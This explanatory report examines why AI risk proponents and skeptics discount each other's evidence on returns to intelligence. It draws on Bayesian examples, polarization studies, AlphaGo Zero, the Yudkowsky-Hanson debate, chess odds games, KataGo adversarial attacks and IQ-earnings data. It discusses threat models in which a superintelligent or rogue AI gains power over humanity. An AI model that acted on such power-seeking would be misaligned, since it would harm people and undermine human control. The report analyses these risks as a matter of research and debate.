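# Why AI risk proponents and skeptics discount each other's evidence on returns to intelligence

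## What is in dispute, and how the same result can weigh differently

Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent can achieve in the world for each increase in its cognitive ability, with its other resources held equal. Their size is one of the main points of disagreement about the dangers of advanced AI. Proponents, who argue that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, usually expect high returns. They think a system far more intelligent than any human could gain power over humanity, where power means the ability to change one's environment and control resources, including against opposition. Skeptics doubt this because they expect returns to shrink as intelligence grows, or think scarce data, slow institutions and chance will limit them. Many skeptics still expect AI to improve a great deal but question how much the improvement will accomplish.

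In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and within weeks became stronger than any human or earlier program. A proponent can take this as a sign that human ability is far from a ceiling. A skeptic can accept the result and still give it little weight, because Go is a closed world with fixed, known rules, a clear score, and practice games that are easy to generate. In this report, a discount is a stated reason like this one for giving an observation little or no weight. Proponents use discounts too, and much of the dispute is about which ones are fair.

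### Who expects what

Among proponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the 2000s that a sufficiently intelligent machine would outmatch humanity as a whole. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over AI research and speed it up sharply. In a May 2026 comparison of the two camps, the journalist Derek Thompson described the process many proponents rely on, recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one.

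The skeptics are a more mixed group. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, holds that growth comes from many small innovations spread across an economy, so no single system can easily pull far ahead. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes that machine intelligence will grow as fast as the proponents' argument requires. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine ability, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, because further work changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere (quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith in Asia Times, 2026). *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal".

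Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, fits neither camp well. Grace lists many gaps in the argument for catastrophe, including that intelligence may not bring power, but still concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, though catastrophe is not overwhelmingly likely.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces disagreements of this sort more to assumptions about history and technological change than to facts about the machines. It cites the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament. Temperament is probably part of it, but the dispute also contains factual claims that people can check one at a time.

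The phrase "each increase" is a weak spot in the definition of returns. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that general intelligence is an ability to reach many goals in many environments, and that reducing it to a single number requires arbitrary choices about what to count. Any scoring formula has an alternative, about as plausible, that ranks the same systems differently. If they are right, a machine that improves hugely at one kind of task and barely at another has no single "amount" of added intelligence against which to measure its gains. It would still make sense to ask about returns, but only for particular combinations of abilities.

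The definition's other condition, "other resources held equal", matters just as much, because copies of an AI system are a resource, like money or allies. In the *Asia Times* essay, Smith accepts that individual intelligence may be near its limit but still expects large productivity gains, partly because firms can run as many copies of an AI system as their data centers allow. Grace also considers quantity, arguing that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. So low returns to intelligence would remove one argument for catastrophe, but not all of them.

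### From resources to power

The proponents' case depends on three links. First, resources such as computing power, data and research effort must produce skill. Second, skill must produce success in the open world, where nobody has listed the rules, important facts are hidden, experiments are costly and other people react. Third, success must produce power. People often use "returns" to mean only the first link. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, uses the word this way when it questions the "marginal returns on cognitive investment".

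Thorstad objects to the same link, arguing that growth fast enough for an intelligence explosion is a very strong assumption. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad counters with evidence that good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

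The chip figures support both sides to a degree, though. Chips kept improving on schedule because the industry put in more labor and capital, and a workforce of AI researchers would be another such increase in inputs. Thorstad grants that falling research productivity is a claim about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, and leaves open how much research machines could supply. Evidence that each improvement takes more research also leaves open what a more skilled system could do with its skill.

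Whether skill brings success in the open world depends on what Grace calls headroom, the room for improvement above human level. Tic-tac-toe has none, since a careful person can already play it perfectly. Weather forecasting may have little, because weather is chaotic and small measurement errors grow until they swamp any prediction. Arithmetic had a lot of headroom before calculators, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. Grace guesses that there is plenty overall but calls the question open. Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic. In a passage that the *Asia Times* essay quotes, they argue that outcomes in many important areas are partly random, so no predictor can eliminate error, and that trained humans are already close to the minimum. Narayanan adds in slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that testing a model does not show whether a product built on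 it is useful.

Whether success leads to power is a separate question. Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day for a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. An AI system would need access to both, and people might refuse it property, votes or positions of trust. Even if it did brilliant work, the proceeds might go to its owners. *AI as Normal Technology* similarly distinguishes capability from power, and attributes human power more to tools than to raw intelligence.

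Each of the standard discounts concerns one of these links. When skeptics call Go a closed world, they deny that skill at the game predicts success in the open world, but they can still accept that more computing power produced more skill. Proponents defend the same link when they say that AI's failures at ordinary work mean little because current systems are not yet real agents, able to pursue a goal over many steps without direction at each one. Proponents' other discount defends the link to power. When skeptics object that very intelligent people do not run the world, proponents answer that humans differ too little in ability for the comparison to reveal much, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

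Much of the evidence concerns only the link from resources to skill. This includes game ratings, benchmark scores, the falling price of computation and Thorstad's figures on research productivity. Someone could accept all of this evidence, from both sides, and still have no settled view about power.

### One result, two weights

The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should count. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule then gives the new degree of belief:

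odds afterwards = likelihood ratio × odds beforehand

A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one.

Suppose returns to intelligence are either high or low, and a program is about to attempt a hard game. The numbers here are invented. If games transfer, meaning that a game result is evidence about power in the real world, a win has probability 0.9 under high returns and 0.09 under low returns, a ratio of 10. If games do not transfer, a win has probability 0.5 either way, and the ratio is 1. Neither observer is sure whether games transfer, so each averages over the two cases.

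A proponent initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to high returns and 0.8 to transfer. The proponent therefore expects a win with probability (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82 if returns are high and (0.8 × 0.09) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.172 if they are low. A skeptic initially assigns 0.1 to each and does the same calculation.

| | Proponent | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a win if returns are high | 0.82 | 0.54 |
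| Probability of a win if returns are low | 0.172 | 0.459 |
| Likelihood ratio of a win | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Belief in high returns before the game | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Belief in high returns after a win | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Belief in high returns after a loss | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Belief that games transfer, before the game | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Belief that games transfer, after a win | 0.86 | 0.04 |

Both people reason correctly from their prior beliefs. A win makes each more confident that returns to intelligence are high, but the gap between them widens from 0.70 to about 0.83.

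In the last row of the table, the win makes the skeptic more confident that games do not transfer, which strengthens the skeptic's reason for discounting it. This follows from the arithmetic, though it can look like stubbornness. If returns are low and games do transfer, a win would have been a surprise, so for someone who believes returns are low, the win is a reason to think games don't transfer.

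With these numbers, ten wins in a row at ten unrelated games would raise the skeptic's probability from 0.10 to 0.82. So a skeptic who has seen many wins and barely changed their estimate must think the wins are all evidence of the same fact, perhaps that computers are good at games. Someone could test whether the wins are related in this way.

### When a discount is only bias

An observer can't easily tell a skeptic who reasons this way from one who just dislikes the result. Psychologists have long studied the second kind of person, and the classic experiment is in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with firm views, half in favor and half against. Every student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that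 it does not. For each study, the student first saw a card with only the result, then a description of the method and critics' objections. As they read, the students used scales from −8 to 8 to rate the studies and report how their own views had changed.

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that found the contrary. Supporters rated the first study 3.1 points better conducted than the second, while opponents rated the second 1.8 points better than the first. By the end, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

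Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the original averages, which show that after reading only a card with a study's result, both groups moved toward that result, though each group moved further when it agreed with the result. The students then read the study's methods and objections to it, which gave them reasons they could use to discount it. After that, each study left supporters more in favor and opponents more against, whichever way its result pointed. Similarly, Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs, search them harder for refutations and then judge them weaker.

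Guess and Coppock repeated the original 1979 experiment with 118 people and got the same lopsided ratings and self-reported drift. But that design gives limited support for the claim that evidence drives people apart, because everyone read both studies, so there was no group with different evidence to compare them with. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different mixes of studies, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence they received. Their article, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, covers three such experiments and reports no sign of backlash in any of them. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also found that genuine polarization is real but infrequent. It is therefore reasonable to expect both sides of the AI dispute to grade evidence unevenly, but not to assume that evidence cannot move them.

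Uneven grading can also be rational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is ahead, but one believes Smith is playing white and the other believes Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player without either making a mistake in reasoning.

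Jern and colleagues apply the idea to the capital punishment study. A supporter of the death penalty might think that most experts disagree with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. To this person, biased researchers might produce a study against deterrence whether or not the death penalty works, while a study in favor is harder to attribute to bias. Reading one of each should therefore leave the supporter more confident that the death penalty deters crime. They offer this as an explanation nobody has ruled out, and do not claim that the students actually thought this way.

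Jern and colleagues also prove that two people who agree on how the evidence arises can update in opposite directions only if some background belief affects what evidence they expect other than by changing how likely they think the hypothesis is. A belief about whether results from games transfer is of this kind. In the worked example, the two observers update in the same direction about returns, which Jern and colleagues call parallel updating, but in opposite directions about transfer.

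To test whether people reason like this, the researchers showed 417 online participants a chart of how common four fictional diseases were, then two contradictory test results for one patient. Everyone saw the same chart, but the pair of test results differed between groups, so that probability theory called for more confidence in some cases and less in others. The participants leaned only slightly in the right direction. Among those also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% grew more certain when theory called for it, compared with 22% in a control condition. Among those not asked, the most common response when theory called for more certainty was to grow less certain.

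### Telling the two apart

Even if background beliefs can justify almost any discount, probability theory supplies one constraint that could help prove a charge of bias. Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions require a person's present opinion to match their own estimate of their future rational opinion. A person who meets this requirement cannot expect the next result to move them, on average, in a particular direction. Dorst thinks these assumptions are too strict, but the worked example's conclusion depends on them too.

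In that example, the constraint requires a proponent who would rise from 0.80 to 0.95 after a win to fall to 0.47 after a loss. A proponent who celebrates the win, but would have answered a loss by saying that games never mattered much, violates it. The skeptic would fall only from 0.10 to 0.09 after a loss, so a loss should do very little to strengthen the skeptic's view. Jern and colleagues describe the extreme case of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green, which no set of background beliefs makes rational.

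When someone discounts a result, readers can ask whether that person stated the reason before the result came in, and whether they also apply it to evidence that supports their own side.

The first question helps identify reasons that someone comes up with only after a result goes against them. Dated predictions can help answer it, and some exist. For most of the gaps in the risk argument, Grace sketched in August 2022 what the world might look like if the gap mattered. If headroom is small, for instance, science might have a brief golden age and then stay very fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, "e.g. not in medicine". A skeptic who now points to slow progress in medicine can cite a forecast made beforehand.

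The second question resembles a remedy for biased judgment that Lord, Lepper and Preston proposed in *Considering the opposite* (1984), which was to get people to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. A skeptic who sets aside wins at Go because Go is a closed world should also set aside an AI system's failure at an unfamiliar puzzle game. A proponent who says that humans are too alike for their incomes to be evidence about returns to intelligence cannot then cite von Neumann as proof of what a little more intelligence can do.

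A discount that fails both questions may still be correct. Someone who first thought of the closed-world objection after losing a bet on Go could still be right about Go. But the objection then needs independent evidence, such as a record of what game-playing programs later achieved outside games.

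## Go and chess programs: the objection that games are closed worlds

In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Hanson publicly debated what AlphaGo Zero meant for the future of AI, and the closed-world objection was central to their debate. How far the objection applies depends on how the program learned.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combined one neural network with a search procedure. The network took in the position on the board and the recent moves. It produced a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who would win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave the program the rules of Go but no human games, so its first moves were random. It then repeated three steps:

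1. Before each move, the program looked ahead with 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed one line of play, favoring moves that had led to good positions before and moves that the network rated highly but the search had rarely tried. When a simulation reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the program averaged that evaluation into the score of every move along the way.
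2. The program played the game out against itself, choosing each move with a probability that rose with the number of times the search had visited it. The rules then determined the winner.
3. The program adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to those of the search, and its estimate of the winner came closer to the actual result.

In symbols, the third step reduced the quantity

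(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's move probabilities and p is the network's. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The cycle works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to pick those moves directly, which makes the next search stronger.

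AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself, and then played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It won 100 games to 0, although the older program had trained for months, starting from human games, and used twelve times as many of Google's specialized chips. A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

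The researchers also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually played previously unknown variants more often. It learned ladders late, though these long capturing sequences are among the first things human players learn.

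### The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about what Yudkowsky calls "foom", a jump in ability over weeks or hours that leaves one AI system far ahead of everything else. Hanson also expected faster growth, but spread across the economy. They disagreed partly about the relative importance of architecture (the basic design of a mind) and content (the knowledge and skills a mind or civilization accumulates). According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, Yudkowsky thought the right architecture could bypass much of human content, while Hanson thought content was the main reason humans had become so powerful.

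Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program was evidence against Hanson. It played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and its simple design did not need parts from many specialized suppliers. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never threatening a professional to playing far beyond any human, without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted such fast progress and had lost money betting against it.

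Yudkowsky conceded that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play", but replied that humans had needed centuries to learn it under the same conditions. In his view, skeptics would still have to argue that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker learns slowly, that humans gathered these facts over centuries, and that AI systems can't quickly learn them from humans. He asked people to write this down as an assumption and look out for evidence against it.

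Hanson answered that computer science had long been producing simple, general tools with superhuman performance. Computers sort lists better than people do, and linear regression makes better predictions from data. He considered AlphaGo Zero a good new tool of this kind, but weak evidence about whether a few such tools will ever be enough to do all the work in an economy. Most software solves problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. Hanson suggested that the complexity of strong, broad systems would be better evidence. The human brain is arguably one such system, and artificial ones would provide more evidence once they existed.

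Both men were arguing about how quickly a system gains ability and whether the gains stay within one project. Those are questions about how resources turn into skill, and neither man presented the Go result as a measure of power. The result does show that much better play was possible than humans had reached in thousands of years of study.

### What is closed about Go

The closed-world objection combines at least five features of Go, and some of them limit transfer much more than others.

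Known rules mattered a great deal to AlphaGo Zero, because they let its search work out exactly which position each move would lead to. The AlphaGo Zero paper rates the full program at 5,185 and the network playing without search at 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A planner that has to guess how the world will respond should gain less from looking ahead. Later work has weakened this part of the objection. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned for itself, though it needed a great many games to learn that model. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) lists MuZero among the programs that Go research inspired.

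Full information now looks like the least important of the five. Go players see the whole board and poker players can't see each other's cards, yet the program Libratus beat top professionals at poker. Tseng and colleagues also describe a method that handled Stratego, in which players hide the identity of their pieces and the tree of possible games is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. But the hidden information in these games is limited to known possibilities. A poker player knows which 52 cards exist, while a general or an investor may not know what kind of fact is missing.

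A more serious limit on the evidence from games is that programs can practice them so quickly. AlphaGo Zero played about nineteen complete games per second during its three-day run, and a person playing five games a day would need some 2,700 years to match that total. Nobody can run clinical trials or elections at that rate, however fast they think.

An AI system can sometimes do without practice games. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the language model Claude wrote a network for Go on a 9×9 board by setting its 1.5 million weights directly. Claude could use code that contained Go logic, but it could not run the network on a board, simulate games or fit the weights to data. The finished network won 85% of 128 games against a trained network of the same size. The opponent was weak because it had learned from only about 700,000 games, and Claude presumably knew a lot about Go from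 human writing. Since that knowledge took the place of practice, Yudkowsky can cite the experiment to argue that intelligence reduces the need for practice, and Hanson can cite it to argue that performance depends on accumulated knowledge.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from a clear score, since every game ended with a known winner. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that systems trained by reward can produce new knowledge, citing a move by the original AlphaGo that went against centuries of accepted Go wisdom. That argument applies wherever someone can specify the reward. This includes formal mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but mostly excludes running a company, where the results arrive late and have many causes.

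The last feature is that players can't draw on outside resources. A Go player can't buy more stones, recruit allies or talk the opponent into resigning a good position. This is the most important difference between Go and the situations in dispute over AI risk, because that dispute is about power. It isn't obvious whether the difference favors the proponents or the skeptics. An AI system in the open world could acquire resources that aren't available in any game, but its human opponents would probably start with far more of them.

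### Chess without a queen

Chess allows a crude test of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing, a handicap known as "odds". For the skeptical 2023 post *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur rated roughly 1,100 played Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549. The amateur lost one game in ten when Stockfish started without its queen, but needed about 50 games to win one when Stockfish was missing only a rook. The post concluded that some imbalances are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome, and that humanity might have such an advantage over a rogue AI system if people caught it early.

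Commenters doubted that Stockfish was a fair test. It had not trained on games that begin without a queen. It also chose moves as if its opponent would reply well, which is a poor approach for a player that needs its opponent to blunder. The discussion led to the prediction that a program built for odds would do much better.

Developers have since built several by training versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero with a model of how humans play. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, could only draw a match against the queen-odds version in bullet chess, where each player typically has about a minute for the game. In blitz, with a few minutes each, Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, also by Kaufman, summarizes a survey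 of queen-odds games that put the break-even blitz rating on the website Lichess at 2,767 when Leela moved first and 2,607 when it didn't. That is close to the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports results over longer games, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports results for a queen given up in exchange for a knight.

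| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Titled players competing for a prize | Only one, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, by 20–14 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2,714 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

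Leela moved at blitz speed even in the long games, so the extra time helped only the humans. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the extra time improved their play by about 600 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player would normally score about 97%. With that much time, an International Master should be an even match for Leela when it starts without a rook, and a strong grandmaster when it starts without a knight. Even so, nobody in Jerusalem won with an extra rook unless a computer check rated their play at least 97% accurate.

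These results count against the claim that a large material advantage makes skill irrelevant, which some people had concluded from the Stockfish games. They also show that the value of an advantage depends on who holds it. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. If a conflict with an AI system moved at the system's own speed, people would be in something like the blitz player's position. They would do better if they could slow it down, but we can't predict from chess whether they could.

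Leela's figures are probably a little too high. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing continue, and that many hurt their results by copying Leela's fast pace. Humans also adapt. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of trying for the prize, and credited the eventual win to many earlier games against the queen-odds programs.

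Both sides have been inconsistent about this evidence, or could easily be. One reviewer of the Stockfish post objected that its author would lose to the new Leela program, and also that chess seemed unlikely to teach anything that generalizes to AI alignment. If the second objection is right, the first hardly matters. Similarly, a skeptic who relied on the Stockfish games can't consistently dismiss the Leela games on the grounds that chess is a closed world.

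### How weak players beat KataGo

A different set of experiments gives skeptics better evidence. KataGo is a Go program in the tradition of AlphaGo Zero, far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

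The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules put KataGo behind. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The ring attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move to look ahead, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million, which can take over an hour per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot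 more than 90% of the time without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the existing adversary almost stopped winning. After further training of its own, the adversary recovered to 47%. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defenses more thoroughly:

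- The first was more training on positions that people had selected by hand. A KataGo network from December 2023 lost 91% of games, at a modest level of search, to an adversary with a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones. A network from May 2024 lost 56% to another ring attack, even with 65,536 simulations per move.
- The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns to train against each other. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations.
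- The third was to replace KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design. The resulting program lost 78% of games at the same level of search.

Each round of training took little compute and protected KataGo against the attacks it had already encountered. It remained vulnerable to new attacks, most of them further versions of the ring, which novices can learn to avoid from a short explanation. The two-stone trick depended on a rule against repeating positions, even though KataGo had trained with that rule and its input marked the moves the rule forbade. So even in a closed world, a superhuman program can be trained with the rules and still overlook some of their consequences.

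A skeptic can fairly say that a rating earned against ordinary opponents overstates a system's power against determined ones. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve outside games. But a proponent can answer that finding the weakness took another AI system, trained for thousands of processor-days. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it in the three years that enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo.

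Although the KataGo adversary and the Leela odds programs suggest opposite conclusions, both trained against a model of one kind of opponent and learned to provoke that opponent's characteristic mistakes. Knowing those mistakes roughly made up for a missing queen in fast chess, and in Go it mattered more than being good at the game. Outside games, the advantage might go to whichever side can study the other more closely. Developers can copy an AI system, freeze it and test it thousands of times, which nobody can do to a person or a government. But an AI system can learn from an enormous written record of how people behave.

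### One record, two readings

Hanson's test was to see how complex broad artificial systems turn out to be, and such systems now exist. The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* considers GPT-3 and GPT-4, the language models that OpenAI released in 2020 and 2023. Both rely mainly on a single network design, the transformer, and variants of it also handle images and speech. By that measure a broad system can be simple, which favors Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has since said that reality went even further in this direction than he had argued. The retrospective found no clear prediction of this in the text of the debate.

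The same models look complicated when judged by what goes into them. Their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written and choose the mix carefully. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists 18 people for work on data, more than it lists for architecture, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to many small changes. This is much closer to Hanson's picture. Whether the models support his view depends on whether detail that a simple program learns for itself counts as complexity, which Hanson did not address in his 2017 reply.

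The retrospective scores several other predictions by comparing how much later events would have surprised each side's followers, which amounts to an informal likelihood ratio.

| Question in the debate | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer emulations of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, slightly |
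| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the content that humans have accumulated? | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |

Overall, it puts Hanson a little ahead. Some commenters reversed its score on sharing, because language models can't pass their internal knowledge to one another and developers mostly train new systems from scratch. Another commenter judged Yudkowsky clearly more accurate on how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, and Hanson more accurate on the importance of computing power and capital.

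The last row of the table lists AlphaGo Zero as evidence that human content is dispensable. Language models are evidence against this, as is DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which needed human games to get started. The retrospective gives the language models more weight only if they are a better guide to future general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero is, and it says this is uncertain. So which side the evidence favors depends on the reader's view about transfer, much as it did for the two observers in the worked example.

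Some parts of the assumption that Yudkowsky wanted people to write down have held up better than others. One part was that AI systems can't quickly absorb what humans have learned over centuries. This has turned out to be false for written knowledge, since a language model absorbs much of it during training. Hanson was right that content matters, but content this easy to copy does little to slow an AI system down.

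The objection also held that any learner, however fast it thinks, acquires new facts about the world slowly. Go and chess can't test this, because a player can learn everything about them by computing. A test would have to compare how many experiments an AI system and people need in a field where each answer requires a real experiment.

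## Highly intelligent people: the objection that humans span too narrow a range

People use their intelligence in the open world, so evidence about them avoids the closed-world objection. If greater intelligence brings greater power, the most intelligent people should be unusually powerful. Skeptics point out that they mostly aren't. Proponents usually reply that human intelligence spans too narrow a range to show the effect clearly, a problem known as range restriction.

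François Chollet made the skeptics' case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, and Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) reprints the central passage. Chollet accepts that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to do well in life than someone with an IQ of 70, but argues that the correlation breaks down at higher scores. He sees no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a large impact on their field than someone with 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Plenty of mediocre scientists score the same. Chollet estimates that about 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and asks how many of them will ever solve a problem a tenth as important as Watson's.

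Chollet's explanation is that surroundings limit what a mind can do, much as in Grace's example of the Stone Age genius. If intelligence were the deciding factor, he writes, people with extreme IQs would "take over the world", as some people fear AI will.

The IQs of successful scientists such as Feynman and Watson are weaker evidence than they seem, because the dispute is about how successful very intelligent people are. About 2% of people have IQs of 130 or more. In 2017 that was some 170 million people, over 3,000 for each of the 50,000 Chollet puts at 170 or above. Even if someone at 170 were a hundred times as likely to make a great discovery as someone at 130, people below 170 would still make about 97% of the discoveries.

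### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, on the website of MIRI, his research institute. He first disputed the facts, quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response to Chollet: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" But he mainly argued that even these people were not very different from everyone else, since their brains were not 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster.

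Their brains also could not have contained much machinery that other people lack. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten inherited parts, and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favor the parts for their combined effect. Any complicated ability in a sexually reproducing species therefore has to be nearly universal. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of a single model, with the same engine in slightly different sizes and the occasional part missing. He concludes that the differences between people do not limit how far intelligence could vary, and cites AlphaGo Zero as a case where the best human performance was not a limit.

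Yudkowsky also argues that von Neumann might have looked much the same whether a mind with 100 times his brain, running a million times faster, could accomplish enormous things or only a little. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and his career is almost no evidence for either possibility.

However, "close to 1" still allows for some difference. If returns to intelligence were very steep, even the small gap between an average person and a brilliant one should have some effect on outcomes, and a large enough sample can detect a small effect.

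Yudkowsky, too, sometimes treats differences between humans as informative. In the same reply he cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people coordinating through an online forum. He takes this as a sign that human brains combine badly, and that one person who is "a little more talented and practiced" can beat a thousand times as much brain. A skeptic could fairly ask why this comparison between humans counts when Chollet's does not.

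### Intelligence and high incomes

The Nordic countries have unusually good data on whether the correlation breaks down at the top, because their armed forces tested most young men and researchers can match the scores to later earnings. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their average wages over eleven years around the age of 40. Average scores rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

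Occupational prestige showed a similar but less pronounced plateau. According to Linköping University (2023), cognitive ability did not account for differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament. These results favor the skeptics, since very high pay and seats in parliament are closer to power than chess skill is.

The plateau may be specific to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, including 336,000 with complete records. The two countries' ability-earnings curves look very similar for the bottom 90% of earners, but in the top tenth the Swedish curve flattens while the Finnish one steepens. In Finland, 29% of the top 1% of earners received the highest of nine test grades, while in Sweden the share with that grade falls steeply above the 97th percentile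 of earnings. Terviö considered whether the countries separate wages from investment income differently, and whether future high earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, but could not explain the difference.

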